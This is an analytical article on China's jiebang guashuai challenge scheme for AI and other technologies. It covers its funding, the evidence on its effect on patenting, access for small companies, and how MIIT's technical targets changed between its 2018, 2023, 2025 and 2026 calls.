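The science ministry divided its 870 million yuan among 16 research tasks, including the chip task. The ministry planned to support up to 39 projects for three to five years each, with an average of about 22 million yuan per project if it filled every place. Chip and sensor projects had to raise two yuan for every yuan of central money, and projects on widely needed technologies had to raise one. The ministry set no such ratio for basic theory, where it wanted work on causal reasoning and on neural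 networks that need less data. A company would have little commercial reason to fund that research alone, and MIIT's scheme offered no help with it.

The science ministry (科技部, 2021) offered up to 176 million yuan for the eight tasks on its own *jiebang guashuai* list for social governance, with between 15 and 30 million for each task. If the ministry pays the full amount, the other funding it required comes to at least 267 million yuan, so central money would cover about 40% of the total.

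Each team had to sign a *junlingzhuang* (军令状), a pledge named after a military officer's promise to complete a mission. The pledge set out the milestones, staged payments, penalties and ownership of the results. Most teams had three years, with a formal check after 18 months. Project leaders could not normally change jobs during the work. If a team failed through lack of effort, the ministry could hold it to account and enter the failure in the team's credit record.

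Teams also had a likely first user. China's Supreme People's Court, for example, would choose at least two senior courts to try a legal knowledge system. MIIT's participants, by contrast, had to find their own customers, which could be a serious obstacle for a new company even if its product worked well.

MIIT's approach also had the advantage of depending less on choosing the right team. The science ministry normally funded one project per task, while MIIT could admit five units per sub-field and let them try different designs, because each extra participant required little more from it than an assessment and a test.

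A commentary by 三思派 (2022), *“揭榜挂帅”机制给创新主体带来的挑战*, which Inner Mongolia's science department republished, recommends *jiebang guashuai* for technology that many companies need and whose goals are clear. Where the goals are vague, it recommends ordinary research grants or long-term funding instead. By this standard, MIIT's chip targets suited a contest far better than its request for a marked rise in the "intelligence" of smart home products.

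The commentary also warns that paying after the result conflicts with how research institutions budget. A laboratory that pays salaries every month cannot easily wait two years for a reward.

### Did *jiebang guashuai* raise innovation?

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and Gong's *“揭榜挂帅”制度能否提升企业创新绩效* (2026). They used 30,250 annual observations from 2013 to 2023 of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Provinces had started their own *jiebang guashuai* schemes at different times and for different industries. Yang and Gong compared changes in patenting at companies whose province had named their industry with changes at other companies over the same period.

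The schemes increased the number of patents that companies were granted jointly with others in the following year. The logarithm of one plus the number of patents rose by 0.042 for all joint patents and by 0.044 for joint invention patents, which must meet a stricter standard. Both increases were statistically significant at the 1% level. For a company with one joint patent a year, an increase of 0.042 means about 0.09 more patents a year, or one extra patent roughly every 12 years.

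The effect on participants may be larger than this small average, because Yang and Gong counted every listed company in a named industry as affected, whether or not it had taken on a task. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. When they matched companies with similar ones outside the schemes, the two figures rose to 0.136 and 0.111.

Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the schemes began, and randomly reassigning the policy 500 times produced estimated effects centred on zero. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the main result. They do less to rule out the influence of other policies, because a province that posts tasks in an industry may start helping it in other ways at the same time.

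Joint patents can also overstate what the challenges achieved. *Jiebang guashuai* encourages organisations to work together, so companies could file more patents jointly without inventing more overall. And a patent does not show that a speech system or chip met its target.

The financial results fit Yang and Gong's argument that the official endorsement and expert review involved in selection reassure outside investors. Companies in the named industries had more loans and share capital, by about 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points of total assets respectively, but no more government subsidies. However, banks may have favoured the same industries for other reasons. Hebei province went further than endorsement in 2022 by telling its government-backed investment funds to pay special attention to approved projects.

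The most important result for AI is that Yang and Gong found no significant effect in industries with a high risk of patent lawsuits. These include electronics and software, where many AI companies belong. Yang and Gong suggest that companies in these industries are wary of joint research because a partner could leak or copy their technology. For all joint patents, the estimate was −0.003 in these industries and 0.060 elsewhere, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For invention patents, the estimates were 0.026 and 0.040, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

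Other research is more descriptive. Rao, Yi and Li (2024), in *"揭榜挂帅"项目组织模式的实施现状及其优化对策*, combined policy analysis, field visits and a survey in places including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. They concluded that the method had produced some technical results but needed improvement, and recommended a platform where participants could find real settings for their products.

None of these studies isolates the effect of MIIT's AI rounds. Yang and Gong's method could not easily do so, because MIIT opened its call to every province at once, leaving none for comparison. A better test would compare applicants that narrowly won a place with those that narrowly missed one, and track their products as well as their patents. Researchers would need MIIT's rankings and test results to do this.

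### Could an unknown company get in?

Supporters of *jiebang guashuai* argue that an open list gives a capable but little-known company a fair chance. Ordinary research programmes often favour senior scientists and famous institutions, whereas anyone can try to meet the goal of a posted task. *The Characteristics and Matching of "List" and "Leader" in the "Enlisting and Leading"* (Zeng, Huang and Yan, 2023) offers some support, based on 1,217 posted tasks and 252 organisations that took them on, across 23 provinces. The companies were mainly young and small or medium-sized, but the universities were mostly high-ranking and the research institutes mostly long established.

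In July 2026 MIIT and six other agencies made the principle more explicit. They repeated Xi's line about heroes and pedigree to the recommending bodies, and told them not to judge projects simply by company size, number of patents or staff titles. They also admitted organisations without legal personality, which earlier AI rounds had excluded.

But the same notice requires three years of sound finances, relevant research experience, and suitable premises, equipment and staff. The application form in MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) requires much the same proof of a company's record as the 2018 form did. A two-year-old company with an excellent product could have little to enter on the form.

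A small company also needed a recommendation. In 2023 a province could generally put forward 15 projects per direction, three times as many as MIIT planned to select nationwide. Central state-owned groups had their own quota of three and could apply to MIIT directly. A small company therefore had to impress provincial officials before MIIT's experts saw its product, and those officials may have preferred a large local employer they already knew.

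There is a reasonable case for checking an applicant's record, because a participant that runs out of money would waste one of the few places. Having to pay for the work is probably a greater barrier to newcomers than the application form. The science ministry's 2021 list was open to companies of any age and to project leaders without degrees or professional titles, but a company leading a project still had to match the central government's funding.

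The later list of AI medical device winners gives some idea of who succeeds. MIIT named 104 projects in the 2024 series. Companies led 64 of the 67 product projects. They included well-known firms such as Mindray, SenseTime and a medical subsidiary of iFlytek, and many specialists in areas such as bowel endoscopy and hearing aids. The other 37 projects were databases, clinical trial centres and centres for using data from everyday care. Hospitals led 35 of these, and a university and a research institute led the other two. West China Hospital in Chengdu led four of the 104 projects.

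Specialist companies can win, though without a list of applicants nobody can tell whether they had the same chance as larger rivals. In the 2025 medical call, MIIT and the drug regulator required products to be "basically finalised" before selection. This suits small companies that need help reaching hospitals but does little for those that still need money to develop a product.

### From speech recognition to humanoid robots

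MIIT kept the basic contest format but changed the technologies it asked for. The 2023 call covered the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and general AI, with goals for 2025. MIIT also brought back the 2018 limits of five selected units and three winning units per direction. It used "direction" both for these four fields and for the 52 tasks within them, so the overall limit on selected units could be either 20 or 260.

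In the general AI part, MIIT replaced separate speech and image products with large models that each had to handle many tasks. By 2025 MIIT was asking for 53 named products, with goals for 2027. The products ranged from computing clusters to software for steelmaking, and none was a stand-alone speech or face recognition system.

| | 2018 call, for 2020 | 2023 call, for 2025 | 2025 call, for 2027 |
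|---|---|---|---|
| Training chip | 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits | Over 500 TFLOPS at 16 bits, at least 128 GB of memory | At least 90% of the 16-bit performance of advanced foreign chips |
| Speech and language | 96% accuracy in Chinese speech recognition | A speech model for over 20 languages and at least 10 tasks | Expert-level reasoning in mathematics, science and logic |
| Vision | Over 90% of faces correctly recognised | A model for over 30 visual tasks | No general vision model |
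| Robots | Home robots in mass production | Humanoids that walk at 4 km/h and run at 9 km/h | Humanoids that perform at least 10 kinds of action with 90% success |

The chip target rose from 128 TFLOPS in the 2021 call to 500 TFLOPS in the 2023 call, slightly above the peak speed listed for Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The new memory requirement also reflects the move to large models.

The most ambitious 2025 target for robots was for an embodied AI model, which had to work on at least three types of robot and complete at least 200 tasks it had not trained on, with a 95% success rate. This tests general ability better than repeating a rehearsed movement does. But the result depends on what counts as a new task, since picking up a mug is hardly new to a robot that has learned to pick up a cup.

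MIIT's security targets became more meaningful too. In 2021 MIIT had counted attack methods, but it now required a testing tool to succeed in at least 80% of its attacks on open-source models. The tool also had to strengthen a model so that unfamiliar attacks succeeded 80% less often, while the model lost no more than 3% of its professional performance.

Many of the 2025 targets also required customers. A steelmaking model had to be in use at three or more companies, and an AI-controlled machine tool needed at least 500 installations. MIIT was now using the scheme to spread AI through manufacturing as well as to improve the technology. A large supplier with existing customers could meet such targets more easily than a start-up.

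On 24 July 2026 MIIT and six other agencies, including the central bank and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, issued a call that extended the format beyond AI. It has 24 topics in six fields, from water-saving equipment to financial technology, and AI is one of the six. The process is still selection, third-party testing and a final choice of winners. Participants again have up to two years, so they can work into the second half of 2028 before their products are due for testing.

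*2026年工信领域创新任务揭榜挂帅工作启动* (Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists goals for 2028. One is an embodied AI model that combines vision, language, touch and the robot's sense of its own position. It must reach at least 96% recognition accuracy across "multiple scenarios", the same percentage MIIT set for speech recognition in 2018.
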